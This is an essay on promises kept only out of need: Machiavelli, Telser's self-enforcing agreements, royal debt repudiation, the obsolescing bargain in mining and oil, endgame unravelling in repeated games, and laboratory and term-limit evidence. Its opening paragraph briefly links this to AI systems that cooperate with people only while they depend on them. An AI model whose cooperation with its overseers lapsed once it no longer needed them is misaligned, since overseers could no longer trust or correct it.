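# Promises That Lapse When the Powerful No Longer Need the Other Side

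## Promises kept because the other side is needed

Some promises hold only while the promiser needs something from the other side. A king repays his bankers because he will want to borrow again. A state honours a treaty because it wants its partner's soldiers or trade. No court can force the promiser to keep such promises, so it matters what happens to them once the need is gone. Economists and historians have studied this mostly through rulers and their creditors, and international lawyers through treaties. AI safety researchers have begun to study the same problem in AI systems that cooperate with people because they currently depend on them.

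The classic statement is the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli's advice in chapter 18 of *The Prince* (1513, quoted here from the 1916 Macmillan edition). He told a ruler not to keep faith when doing so would work against him and "when the reasons that caused him to pledge it exist no ...". Both conditions must hold, and Harvey Mansfield's modern translation of the chapter, *In What Mode Faith Should Be Kept by Princes*, also joins them with "and". The advice therefore doesn't permit a ruler to betray an ally he no longer needs if he loses nothing by standing by him. Machiavelli defended the advice by arguing that other men are bad and would not keep faith with the ruler either.

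Machiavelli presents the same thing as plain fact in his *Discourses on Livy*. He retells the story of the Caudine Forks, where the Samnites, a people at war with Rome, trapped a Roman army in a pass and let it go, disarmed, in return for a peace. Once the army was home, one of the consuls who had agreed to the peace told the Senate that it bound only the men who had promised it, not the Roman people. The Senate handed those men over to the Samnites, who did not detain the consul, and Rome considered itself free. Machiavelli remarks that princes always break forced promises when the force is gone, and that they also break their other promises when the reasons for making them are gone. He leaves the question of whether they should to *The Prince*. His prediction can be tested against history, and it could be right even if the advice in that book is bad.

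The stronger party to a promise is the one that nobody can force to keep it, and the weaker party is the one that relies on it. The stronger party in this sense need not be larger or better armed, and the roles can switch. The Samnites had the Romans at their mercy in the pass, but a few weeks later they could only hope that Rome would honour its word. The weaker party's leverage is whatever it can withhold from the stronger party, or the harm it can do to it. The stronger party's dependence is its need for something the weaker party supplies that is hard to get elsewhere.

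### The basic condition

Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned the thought into a theory. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers agreements that no outsider enforces, and the book chapter of the same name that Telser (1987) published later has Machiavelli's passage at its head. John Veitch, an economic historian, applied the idea to medieval kings who seized their subjects' property or disowned their loans. As Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, restates it, a self-enforcing agreement has three features:

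1. Both parties carry out the terms only as long as each gains more by continuing the agreement than by ending it.
2. Each party has to determine for itself whether the other has violated the terms.
3. A party that finds a violation has only one remedy, which is to end the relationship.

A self-enforcing promise is one the promiser keeps only because keeping it is worth more to him than breaking it. Nobody awards damages for a breach or rules on whether it was deliberate or accidental.

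When is it worth more? Telser's answer is that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from going on. To put numbers on this we need a model in which the same parties meet again and again and can react to what happened before, which game theorists call a repeated game. We also need a discount factor, *d*, a fraction between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of a gain of 1 a period from now. Let *v* be what the relationship brings the stronger party in each period, and *g* the one-time gain from breaking the promise, over and above what keeping it would bring today. Next year's dealings are worth *dv* today, those of the year after *d*²*v*, and so on without end. The series adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*), and so the stronger party keeps its promise if

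*d* × *v* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

Suppose a ruler would gain 100 by repudiating a debt, that is, by denying that it binds him at all. The lender is worth 12 a year to him, and his discount factor, *d*, is 0.9. Next year's 12 is therefore worth 10.8 today, and all future years together are worth 108. That is more than 100, so he pays. Then a rival lender arrives who could provide some of what the first lender does, and the first lender's value to the ruler drops to 10 a year. The relationship is now worth 90, which is less than the ruler would gain by repudiating, so he repudiates.

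The first lender has as much money as before and offers it on the same terms. But *v* is what the ruler would lose without this particular lender, which depends on who else is willing to lend. The rival is a replacement, a new source of what the weaker party used to supply.

The lender's value fell by only a sixth, and a fall of 8 percent would have been enough, since the tipping point is about 11.1 a year. Yet he loses everything, because of the third of Telser's features. If the lender's only answer to a breach is to walk away, he will walk away from a small breach as well as a large one, and a ruler who has decided to accept that has no reason to repudiate only half the debt. A small change in need can therefore produce a complete break, as can small changes elsewhere. If the lender is still worth 12 a year but the ruler is slightly less patient, with a discount factor of 0.89, the ruler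 values the relationship at about 97 and repudiates. Telser also has the promiser weigh the chance of detection. If the ruler thinks there is one chance in ten that the lender will never notice the breach, he puts his expected loss at 97.2 rather than 108, and again repudiates.

A lender who saw the rival coming might avert this sudden collapse by cutting his interest. If he cut it until he was worth, say, 11.2 a year to the ruler, the relationship would be worth 100.8 and the debt would stand. The weaker party's terms may therefore worsen for years before any promise breaks. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, allows for something of the kind in his account of medieval lending: a ruler who taxes his lenders takes part of their income, whereas one who repudiates takes their capital, so he has reason to keep his promise to leave the capital alone for as long as the taxes are worth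 more to him. But a lender can concede only so much before lending becomes unprofitable. He also has to guess at the ruler's figures, and the ruler gains by exaggerating the rival's offer.

The formula also assumes that the dealings have no known last round. If both sides can see the end coming, cooperation may fail well before then.

### Other reasons for breaking a promise

A promiser who still needs the other side may break a promise because he cannot pay. Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, borrowed the equivalent of about 60 percent of his country's annual output and stopped payments to his bankers four times. Drelichman and Voth (2013), in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, examined the 434 surviving short-term loan contracts from his reign and argue that he lacked ready cash. Most of the contracts they could analyse already adjusted the terms to events such as the arrival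 of the silver fleet from America, and they regard the payment stops as responses to larger shocks, above all wars, that were hard to write into a contract. The settlements that followed support this view. Philip needed his bankers as much as ever, so he negotiated with them after he defaulted. In 1575 he suspended payment on loans of 14.6 million ducats. Two years later he settled, giving the bankers long-term bonds worth on average 62 percent of what he owed, and as part of the settlement a group of them offered him 5 million ducats in new loans. After the last stop, in 1596, the bankers accepted a cut of 20 percent within a year and soon lent again. His loans did not become more expensive after the stops.

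Even here, need may have had some influence on who went unpaid. A shortage of money explains why somebody had to wait, but not why it was the bankers. Philip never defaulted on his long-term bonds. Many members of the Castilian elite held them, and Drelichman and Voth point out that this gave the king more to lose by defaulting.

Other promisers never meant to keep their word. Machiavelli's example in *The Prince* is Pope Alexander VI, who he says "did nothing else but deceive men" and always found someone to believe him. Such a promise does not lapse when a need ends, because the condition for keeping it was already unmet when the pope made it. A period of honest performance is only weak evidence that a promiser is sincere. Barzel argues that a ruler whose lenders are useful to him only as a source of loans does best to let the debt grow and repudiate it when it is worth most, and until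 then he will look like a reliable borrower.

A ruler may also break a promise because the gain from breaking it has grown, even though he needs the other side as much as before. If the lender is still worth 12 a year but the gain from repudiation rises from 100 to 110, the ruler breaks his promise to a lender who is just as useful as before. Oil is the best-documented example. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments are more likely to take over foreign oil companies when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. In an earlier summary of the work for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, they count 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs, and they almost stopped when prices came down in the 1980s and 1990s. The companies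 were still useful, since past expropriations had cost the countries concerned output and national income. Governments could have raised taxes along with the price and left the companies a reason to go on investing, but the three economists argue that such a contract has no outside enforcer. The government would have to enforce it against itself, so the tax schedule is another self-enforcing promise, and it comes under strain just when the price is high.

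I would not want to lean too hard on the line between a larger prize and a smaller need.

A price boom also fills the treasury, so the government needs less foreign capital. Similarly, in Barzel's model, either an urgent need for funds or the arrival of rival lenders can lead a ruler to confiscate, and both may happen in the same year.

International law has a doctrine that sounds close to Machiavelli's advice, but its conditions are strict. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1980) allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of what the state still has to do. A state cannot use the article to leave a treaty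 that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on leaving an energy treaty, adds that states may invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances.

The law differs from Machiavelli's advice in its condition about the extent of the obligations. When a state stops needing its partner, it usually still owes the same things, such as the same annual payment or the same land left alone. It has lost only its motive for performing, and article 62 does not release it for that. Hardship does not dissolve a treaty either. In 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube, and pleaded necessity among other grounds. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) holds that necessity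 can at most excuse a state for not performing while the necessity lasts, and that the duty revives when it ends. A state that has merely lost interest can still claim that circumstances have changed. Machiavelli expected this, since he thought a prince never lacks a legitimate reason to excuse a breach, so the reason a government gives is poor evidence of why it acted.

For any broken promise, one has to ask first what the stronger party needed from the weaker one and how hard it was to get elsewhere, and then what ended the need. It may have been a replacement, the completion of the task that required help, or the loss of the weaker party's power to do harm. The need should have fallen, or the stronger party should have seen that it was about to fall, before the breach. The hardest question is whether another cause explains the breach equally well, as an empty treasury often does. The most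 useful evidence for answering it, where it exists, is a comparison between two partners of the same ruler in the same bad year, one of whom he still needed.

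## How a foreseen end undoes cooperation early

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study dealings with a known last round. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, he gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because he gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects.

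Suppose the same two people play ten rounds, and both know there will be ten. In the tenth round they have no future dealings to protect, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now. Cooperating would lower his payoff in the ninth round without raising it in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Two players who could have earned 10 each earn nothing, and the same would happen over a thousand rounds. Economists call this reasoning from the last round back to the first backward induction. The endgame problem is the loss of the motive to cooperate when the last dealing is in sight.

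### A ruler who knows when he will stop borrowing

The ruler of the earlier example, who would gain 100 by repudiating, pays because an endless run of loans worth 12 a year comes to 108 at his discount factor of 0.9. Suppose instead that a new silver mine will free him from borrowing in a known year. If *T* years of need remain after this one, future loans are worth

108 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ)

With 25 years to go, this comes to 100.2, and he still pays. A year later it comes to 99.4, and he repudiates, although he will want loans for another 24 years.

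The lender can make the same calculation. He doesn't want to be owed money when 24 years remain, so he stops lending when 25 remain. But then the ruler, who will need loans for another 25 years, has none left to lose, so he repudiates his debt at that point. A lender who foresees this stops when 26 years remain, which gives the ruler a reason to repudiate then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The lender never makes the first loan, even if the mine is a century away.

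Lending less does not solve the problem. If the ruler stood to gain only 50, six more years of need would be enough to make him pay. But this would only delay the unravelling, because in the last year of need he gains by repudiating a debt of any size. The 25-year figure depends only on how the ruler sees his own interest. The collapse back to the first loan also depends on the lender working through every later year, the ruler expecting him to do so, and each being sure that the other is calculating in the same way.

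An uncertain end is less destructive. Let *p* be the chance each year that the need ends before the next. A loan a year from now is then worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*) of its value today instead of 0.9. With that number in the basic condition, the ruler pays as long as *p* is below about 0.8 percent. At 0.5 percent the future is worth 102.8 to him, and at 1 percent only 98.1. The margin is thin because the example began close to the point where the ruler stops paying. If the lender were worth 20 a year, the ruler would pay as long as *p* was below about 7 percent.

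A ruler's need for loans supports lending if it has a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, which means it lasts 200 years on average. The same need would not support lending if everyone knew it would last exactly 200 years and both sides reasoned backwards from the final year. When the end is random, the ruler is in the same position every year, so he never knows that the loans are nearly over.

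But the chance also has to stay low. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with no last round, in which the chance of another round keeps falling towards one half. Each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5, so he gains 3 by defecting. Once that chance is close to one half, all future cooperation is worth only about 2. Both players know this will happen, so cooperation unravels back to the first round, however patient they are at the start. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, he gains only 2, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate throughout. By the same logic, a lender to our ruler has to worry about future risk as well as this year's. If both expect the yearly chance to rise above 0.8 percent for good, say because rival banks are growing, the promise is already unreliable.

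### Why cooperation need not collapse

People who play the game in laboratories usually do cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain how selfish, rational players could do so. It calls the players Row and Column and drops the assumption that each is certain about the other. Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. In fact Row is selfish. If he defects while Column is cooperating, he reveals this, and by backward induction both then defect to the end. Betrayal therefore gains him at most 1.5 in total, however many rounds are left. Continuing to play tit for tat is worth more the longer the game has to run, because Column, who may be facing a genuine tit-for-tat player, has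 reason to go on cooperating, so Row cooperates when enough rounds are left.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit set by the size of the doubt, not the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a doubt of 10 percent, their formula rules out defection until 73 rounds remain, in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both players. A game of a thousand rounds then has at least 927 rounds of cooperation, but the formula guarantees none in a game of fifty. They point out that the formula is too pessimistic. When Column is certain of facing a tit-for-tat player, it allows up to ten rounds with defection, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

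The doubt may only be about what the other player knows. Row keeps pretending to be unselfish even if Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar result when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

But the kind of doubt matters. If the players merely suspect each other of enjoying mutual cooperation for its own sake, both must have this suspicion for cooperation to be possible, and even then they may still defect in every round. The tit-for-tat case also offers a weaker party only limited comfort. Doubt delays a selfish Row's defection but doesn't prevent it, and Column learns nothing from Row's good conduct in the early rounds, because a selfish Row and a genuine tit-for-tat player behave alike until the last stretch.

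Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found a way to sustain cooperation that doesn't depend on doubt. Backward induction destroys cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one stable outcome, mutual defection. Suppose the players have a third option, a boycott. If both boycott, each loses 1, and anyone who does something else while the other boycotts loses 2. The last round now has two stable outcomes, mutual defection (worth 0 to each player) and mutual boycott (worth −1), because in either one neither player gains by changing his own choice alone. The players can therefore agree to cooperate in every round but the last, then defect if no one has cheated and boycott if anyone has. Cheating in the next-to-last round gains a player 0.5 but loses him 1 in the last, so neither cheats. The threat is credible because a player who expects a boycott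 does best to join it.

Their theorem covers games in which every player has two one-round equilibria that give him different payoffs. If the game is long enough, the players can attain almost any average payoffs the game allows, provided each gets at least what he could secure if the others tried to keep his payoff as low as possible. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In their 1998 article, Benoît and Krishna divide any long game into a first part and an end-game, and ask whether the players can still threaten one another in the end-game. A fairly small threat is enough, since it only has to stop the unravelling from starting. A lender who could still harm the ruler after the last loan would have such a threat, if he had reason to carry it out when the time came.

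In the example, the player who was cheated might not carry out the boycott, because it would hurt both players and both would gain by agreeing to forget the matter. If they foresee such an agreement, the threat deters nobody. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, acknowledge that equilibria relying on such threats may be vulnerable to renegotiation, and examine which outcomes survive it.

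Players can also escape the endgame problem if they will accept slightly less than the best possible result. The 1998 article shows that any such tolerance, however small, is enough to support cooperation in a long game, provided that the stakes of each round can be made as small as one likes and the one-round equilibrium leaves both players worse off than they need be. A little tolerance would not stop the ruler who would gain 100 by repudiating, but a lender could make use of it by running the debt down until the ruler would gain very little by repudiating.

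### The obsolescing bargain

In these models, something outside the relationship ends one side's need for the other, but often their dealings themselves end it. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described the best-known case in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a copper mine needs a foreign company's capital and skills. The company gets good terms because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has built the mine, it cannot move it, and local engineers learn to run it. The government then raises taxes, demands part ownership, or takes the mine.

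The investor's future value to the government falls just as the gain from breaking the promise rises. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall describe a government restrained by its long-term interest in good relations with the investor. That interest weakens if the investor has little left to bring.

Governments did break many such contracts in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Price or politics*, Duncan (2006) collected expropriations in seven minerals from 1960 to 2002 by the eight largest developing-country exporters of each. He counts any seizure, compulsory state share or targeted tax increase that the contract did not provide for. There were 50 cases: 20 seizures, 12 increases in the state's share and 18 tax increases. Chile, Peru, Zaire and Zambia all took over foreign copper mines, wholly or in part, between 1967 and 1974. The main bauxite exporters,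 including Jamaica and Guinea, followed in 1974 and 1975. The table shows the cases alongside the average real price of the minerals, where 1 is the average for the whole period.

| Years | Expropriations | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | 12 | 1.03 |
| 1970–1979 | 37 | 1.32 |
| 1980–1989 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 1990–2002 | 0 | 0.67 |

Vernon's argument explains why a finished mine is vulnerable to expropriation, but it doesn't explain this timing well. Companies had opened their mines in different years, so their bargaining power should have weakened at different times. Duncan attributes the timing to prices. He found that expropriations coincided with price booms, in Australia and Canada as well as in developing countries, much as Guriev and colleagues found for oil. Many of the old contracts relied on export taxes, so when prices rose, the companies' profits grew much faster than the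 governments' revenue. Higher prices therefore increased what governments could gain from expropriation, rather than reducing their need for the companies.

Price does not fully explain the pattern either, because the number of expropriations fell from twelve in the 1960s to one in the 1980s even though minerals were on average slightly more expensive by then. One likely reason is that governments had already taken most of what there was to take. Duncan's observations are by mineral, country and year, not by mine, so we cannot tell from them whether governments took mature mines and spared new ones. Comparing the two would be the most direct test of Vernon's idea.

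On a rival account, dependence on foreign companies helped cause the breach by creating resentment. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) examines 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985. Of the more than 300 governments in the 79 countries studied, 28 carried out 374 of these acts. They took foreign firms in every major sector, including banks and factories, and not only mines whose costs were already sunk. Most of these governments came to power by force or at independence, in countries where foreigners held a commanding position. Kennedy concludes that they were reacting against dependence on foreigners.

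The decline of expropriation after the 1970s offers a partial test. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin, whose figures Kennedy used, gave four reasons for it. Governments had nationalised almost all of mining and oil by 1976, colonial memories were fading, officials had learned to control foreign firms by regulation, and the oil shocks and rising debts had made foreign capital more necessary. The last reason fits the idea that governments keep promises while they need the other side. More capable officials had less need of the foreign firm, which should have led to more seizures, but they could also get more out of it without seizing anything. Kennedy expected that a growing need for capital might provoke a new round of expropriations. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline continued and supported Kobrin's reasons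 for it. This is evidence against Kennedy's forecast, but it covers only a dozen years.

Researchers found much weaker support for Vernon's idea in manufacturing. A plausible reason is that a manufacturer often keeps supplying new designs and processes after it has built the factory, while a mining company may have little to add once the mine is working.

### Teaching slowly in order to stay needed

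A party whose leverage is knowledge can decide how fast to give it away. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models an expert who trains a novice who has no money. The novice can leave at any time and use what he has learned. He is the stronger party because nobody can make him stay or pay. The expert's leverage is the knowledge he has not yet handed over, so if he taught everything on the first day, he would get nothing for it.

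Under the expert's best plan, he first teaches the novice, free of charge, just enough to produce a fraction 1/*e*, about 37 percent, of what a fully trained person would produce. After that, the novice pays for each further lesson with everything he has earned since the last. In Garicano and Rayo's 2013 working paper of the same title, the novice's output grows from one period to the next at the rate of interest until he knows everything, and the training lasts about 1 + 1/|ln *d*| periods, where *d* is the discount factor. That is ten or eleven periods when *d* is 0.9 and about twenty when it is 0.95.

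Cooperation between the expert and the novice does not unravel, even though both know when the last lesson will come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the novice already produces 90 percent of full output before the final lesson, which adds the remaining 10 percent in every period from then on. That stream of extra output is worth ten times its per-period amount, or one period's full output. The price of the lesson is the novice's last period's earnings with interest, which comes to the same amount, so he is just willing to pay. He pays when he receives the lesson. Unlike the ruler, who owes a large sum for past services at the end of his borrowing, the novice never owes anything, because the expert always holds back enough knowledge to make the next payment worthwhile.

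This protection is wasteful, because the expert in the model could teach everything at once, and each period of delay loses output the novice might have produced. Patience makes a ruler more likely to keep his promise to a lender, but here it increases the waste. A patient novice will accept slower teaching for the sake of what is still to come, and the expert takes advantage of that. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, add that apprentices may also work inefficiently hard for little or no wage.

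The plan works only if the novice cannot learn the rest elsewhere or work it out alone. The expert's income stops when the lessons end. In their 2013 paper, Garicano and Rayo consider an expert who also owns something the novice will keep needing, such as a trademark or a factory. If the novice could produce only 70 percent as much without that asset, the expert can collect the other 30 percent as a fee in every period after the training ends.

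Garicano and Rayo, relying on press reports, illustrate the danger of neglecting this with Danone, the French food company, which formed a joint venture in 1996 with Wahaha, a Chinese maker of children's drinks. Danone wanted a share of the Chinese market, and Wahaha wanted Danone's technology. By 2007 Wahaha could make all the drinks by itself, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel business. Danone owned 51 percent of the venture, but it lost in the Chinese courts, and an arbitration body in Wahaha's home city ended the agreement to transfer the trademark. When the companies settled in 2009, Wahaha kept the intellectual property and Danone received 300 million dollars, so Danone's legal rights had some value. Garicano and Rayo argue that Danone should have used trademarks and other intellectual property from the start to make leaving less attractive to Wahaha.

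## How people behave when the end is near

In laboratory experiments, people behave more like players who are unsure whether the others are selfish than like players who reason backwards from the last round. But they need practice before they cooperate until the last few rounds, and with still more practice they begin to defect earlier.

### Learning to defect

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times, changing opponents after each game. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if they both cooperated and 10 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

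The students had to learn to cooperate before they learned to stop cooperating. In the fifth game, only 3 of the 18 pairs cooperated from the start for at least four rounds and then, once someone defected, defected to the end. In the last five games, 96 percent of pairs did so. By then the students were also planning to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker used the students' choices and written reasons to work out the round in which each student planned to start defecting. The average fell from round 9.2 in the thirteenth game to round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, though by the end it ranged from 5.5 to 9.0 across the six groups the students played in.

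Selten and Stoecker explain the drift as a simple kind of learning. A student whose opponent defected first often plans to defect one round sooner next time. A student who defected first may have done so too early, so he sometimes waits one round longer. The long-run result depends on the balance between these two reactions, and a small change in that balance can have a large effect. In one of their calculations for a large population, raising the chance of the first reaction from 26.4 to 26.5 percent moved almost all defection from the last three rounds to the first three.

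Later experiments disagreed about whether experience makes people defect earlier or later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five of them, with 340 subjects in all, and ran a new one in which most subjects played 30 games. They found two kinds of learning with opposite effects on when people first defect. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating as long as the other player does until a chosen round and then defecting for good. In the new experiment, 60 percent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 85 percent in the last. Players who adopt a threshold stop defecting by accident in the early rounds, so the average first defection can come later even while players are moving their thresholds earlier. Among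 pairs who got past the first round in the most favourable version of the game, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by about one round for every ten games played.

Payoffs and length had a large effect on how people began. As before, mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0, but a lone defector now gets 1 + *g* and the other player loses *l*. Suppose that a player considers only two plans for a game of *H* rounds: to defect throughout, or to cooperate until the other defects. Cooperating is the better plan if he thinks the chance that the other player has chosen it too is greater than

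*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*)

In the previous section's ten-round game, where *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1, a chance of about 11 percent is enough. Embrey and colleagues used two game lengths and two sets of payoffs. The "hard" payoffs had a high reward for defecting and a heavy loss for the victim, while the "easy" payoffs were milder.

| Game | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
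|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same belief, and people opened them in much the same way. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mostly by making it worth more. If the main reason were that people cannot reason back through so many rounds, which is a common explanation, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation than the four-round one.

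Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned, then simulated many more games to see where the drift would end. In the easy eight-round game, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round after a thousand games, though the rate was slowly falling. When the same simulated players faced the hard payoffs, the rate fell below 10 percent within 50 games. People who look trustworthy under one set of payoffs may therefore quickly stop cooperating under another.

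Theory also predicts that an uncertain end does less damage than a known one. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, tested this on 180 students in groups of four. Each student received five tokens a round. A token was worth a dollar to a student who kept it, or 50 cents to every member of the group if it went into a common pot. Some groups knew they would play 6 rounds and others knew they would play 11. The rest rolled a die after each round, with a five in six chance of playing another. All groups began by contributing about half their tokens. Towards the end of the 11-round game, contributions fell to about half a token per student, while in the groups with a random end they stayed near two and a half. Only about 4 of the 15 random groups would be expected to reach an eighth round, however, so the late comparison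 rests on few people. Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in total contributions, but they also provide some evidence that people contribute more in late rounds when they don't know which round is the last.

### How many still cooperate in the last round

In Embrey and colleagues' later games, 3 or 4 percent of players cooperated in the last round. This is a poor measure of how many people have a motive other than future gain, because both players chose at the same moment. Someone willing to return cooperation may have defected because he expected the other player to defect.

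In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) used a game in which one player moved first and the other second. After each round, the game had a 60 percent chance of continuing. The second mover had to state in advance what he would do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first mover cooperated or defected and whether the round was the last. His answers for the last round show what he would do when the other player could no longer reward or punish him. In that round, returning cooperation cost him 11 points, or 1.65 euros.

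When the game was going to continue, 48 percent of second movers' answers returned cooperation for cooperation. Only 14 percent did so both then and in the last round, so about seven in ten of those who were cooperating stopped when the game was ending. A further 7 percent returned cooperation only in the last round, which looks more like confusion than principle. These shares are rough because the main version had just 30 second movers, each of whom played the game once. Reuben and Suetens found no significant difference in behaviour in two control versions, in which players knew before choosing whether the round was the last.

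Cooperation between the observed pairs fell by 33 percentage points in the last round. First movers who stopped cooperating account for 19 of these points. They probably expected betrayal rather than hoped to exploit their partners, since second movers hardly ever cooperated with a defector. Second movers who had cooperated only for the sake of the future account for the other 14. Most of the fall therefore came from people protecting themselves, like a lender who stops lending before the ruler can repudiate the debt.

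A much longer experiment found more people who keep cooperating. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 113 Americans and Canadians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants played twenty ten-round games a day on twenty consecutive weekdays, and 94 of them completed the experiment. The first defection moved earlier for about a week, as in the shorter experiments, and then stopped moving. In at least four out of five of their games from the seventh day on, 36 of the 94 (38 percent) cooperated until their partner defected. They did so even though they earned less than the others on every day but the first.

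These players also changed which strategy was best for the others. Mao and colleagues simulated a population in which selfish players learn from experience what others do. Without steadfast cooperators, defection spread back to the first round. When 40 percent were steadfast, most of the selfish players waited until round 9 or later to defect, and cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. The tipping point was about 10 percent steadfast cooperators. A minority with other motives can thus keep a selfish majority cooperating for most of the game, though not in its last rounds.

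That minority was 9 percent in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, where three of the 35 students refused on principle to defect first in any of the later games. Reuben and Suetens put it at 14 percent, and Mao and colleagues at 38. The last figure probably overstates how many people cooperate for reasons other than need. Mao's players could guess that they would meet the same people again, and in the exit survey some defended cooperation as the rational choice in so long an experiment. Others spoke of fairness, guilt or the other player's interests. On the other hand, a single session of Mao's experiment would have overstated the number of steadfast players, since more than 40 percent seemed steadfast at first and some of them gave up after days of losing out. I would put the share somewhere between a tenth and a third when strangers play for small stakes.

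### Officials who cannot stand again

An agreed last round differs from a partner becoming useless. In the last round of these games, the other player's cooperation is worth as much as ever, but he can no longer respond to a betrayal. A ruler who has found a silver mine no longer needs his old lender's money, but the two may go on dealing with each other for decades, and each year's payment is a new temptation to default. The experiments measure how many people will give up one last gain, which is not enough to estimate how many would go on paying year after year.

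Officials who have reached a term limit are closer to the ruler's position, because they govern for a whole term after they have stopped needing people's votes. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared American state governors who could run again with those who could not, from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending per head were higher under governors who could not run again. The limit had this effect when the governor was a Democrat, and state income was lower as a result.

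But when Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect had gradually disappeared. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. In the early years, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so voters had already re-elected a governor who was in his last term, and he had four more years of experience. He had less reason to work for the voters, but he was probably better at the job.

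Alt and colleagues separated the two effects by studying 14 states that raised their limit for governors from one term to two between 1950 and 2000. Under first-term governors who could run again, spending per head was about 5 percent lower and taxes about 4 percent lower than under first-term governors who could not. The state also paid slightly less to borrow, and its economy grew 0.7 percentage points faster a year. Among governors who could not run again, spending was about 4 percent lower and taxes 3 percent lower under those in their second term than under those in their first. The gain from selection and experience was about as large as the loss from reduced effort, which would explain why the original effect seemed to disappear.

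Lower spending is good performance only if voters want it, which this literature assumes. The results for growth and borrowing costs are easier to interpret. The prospect of two terms may also attract better candidates, in which case the study would overstate the effect of wanting re-election. Alt and colleagues found that governors elected after the change had slightly more political experience, but the difference was less than two years and not statistically significant.

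Corruption is closer to a broken promise than a high budget is. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal audits of Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27 percent less than those who could not. To make the groups comparable, they compared mayors who had barely won a second term with first-term mayors who had barely won their first election and later won another. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, object that these may still be different kinds of politician, because the second-term mayors won their first election by any margin and barely won their second, while the first-term mayors barely won their first and won their second by any margin. This difference could make the estimated effect too large or too small.

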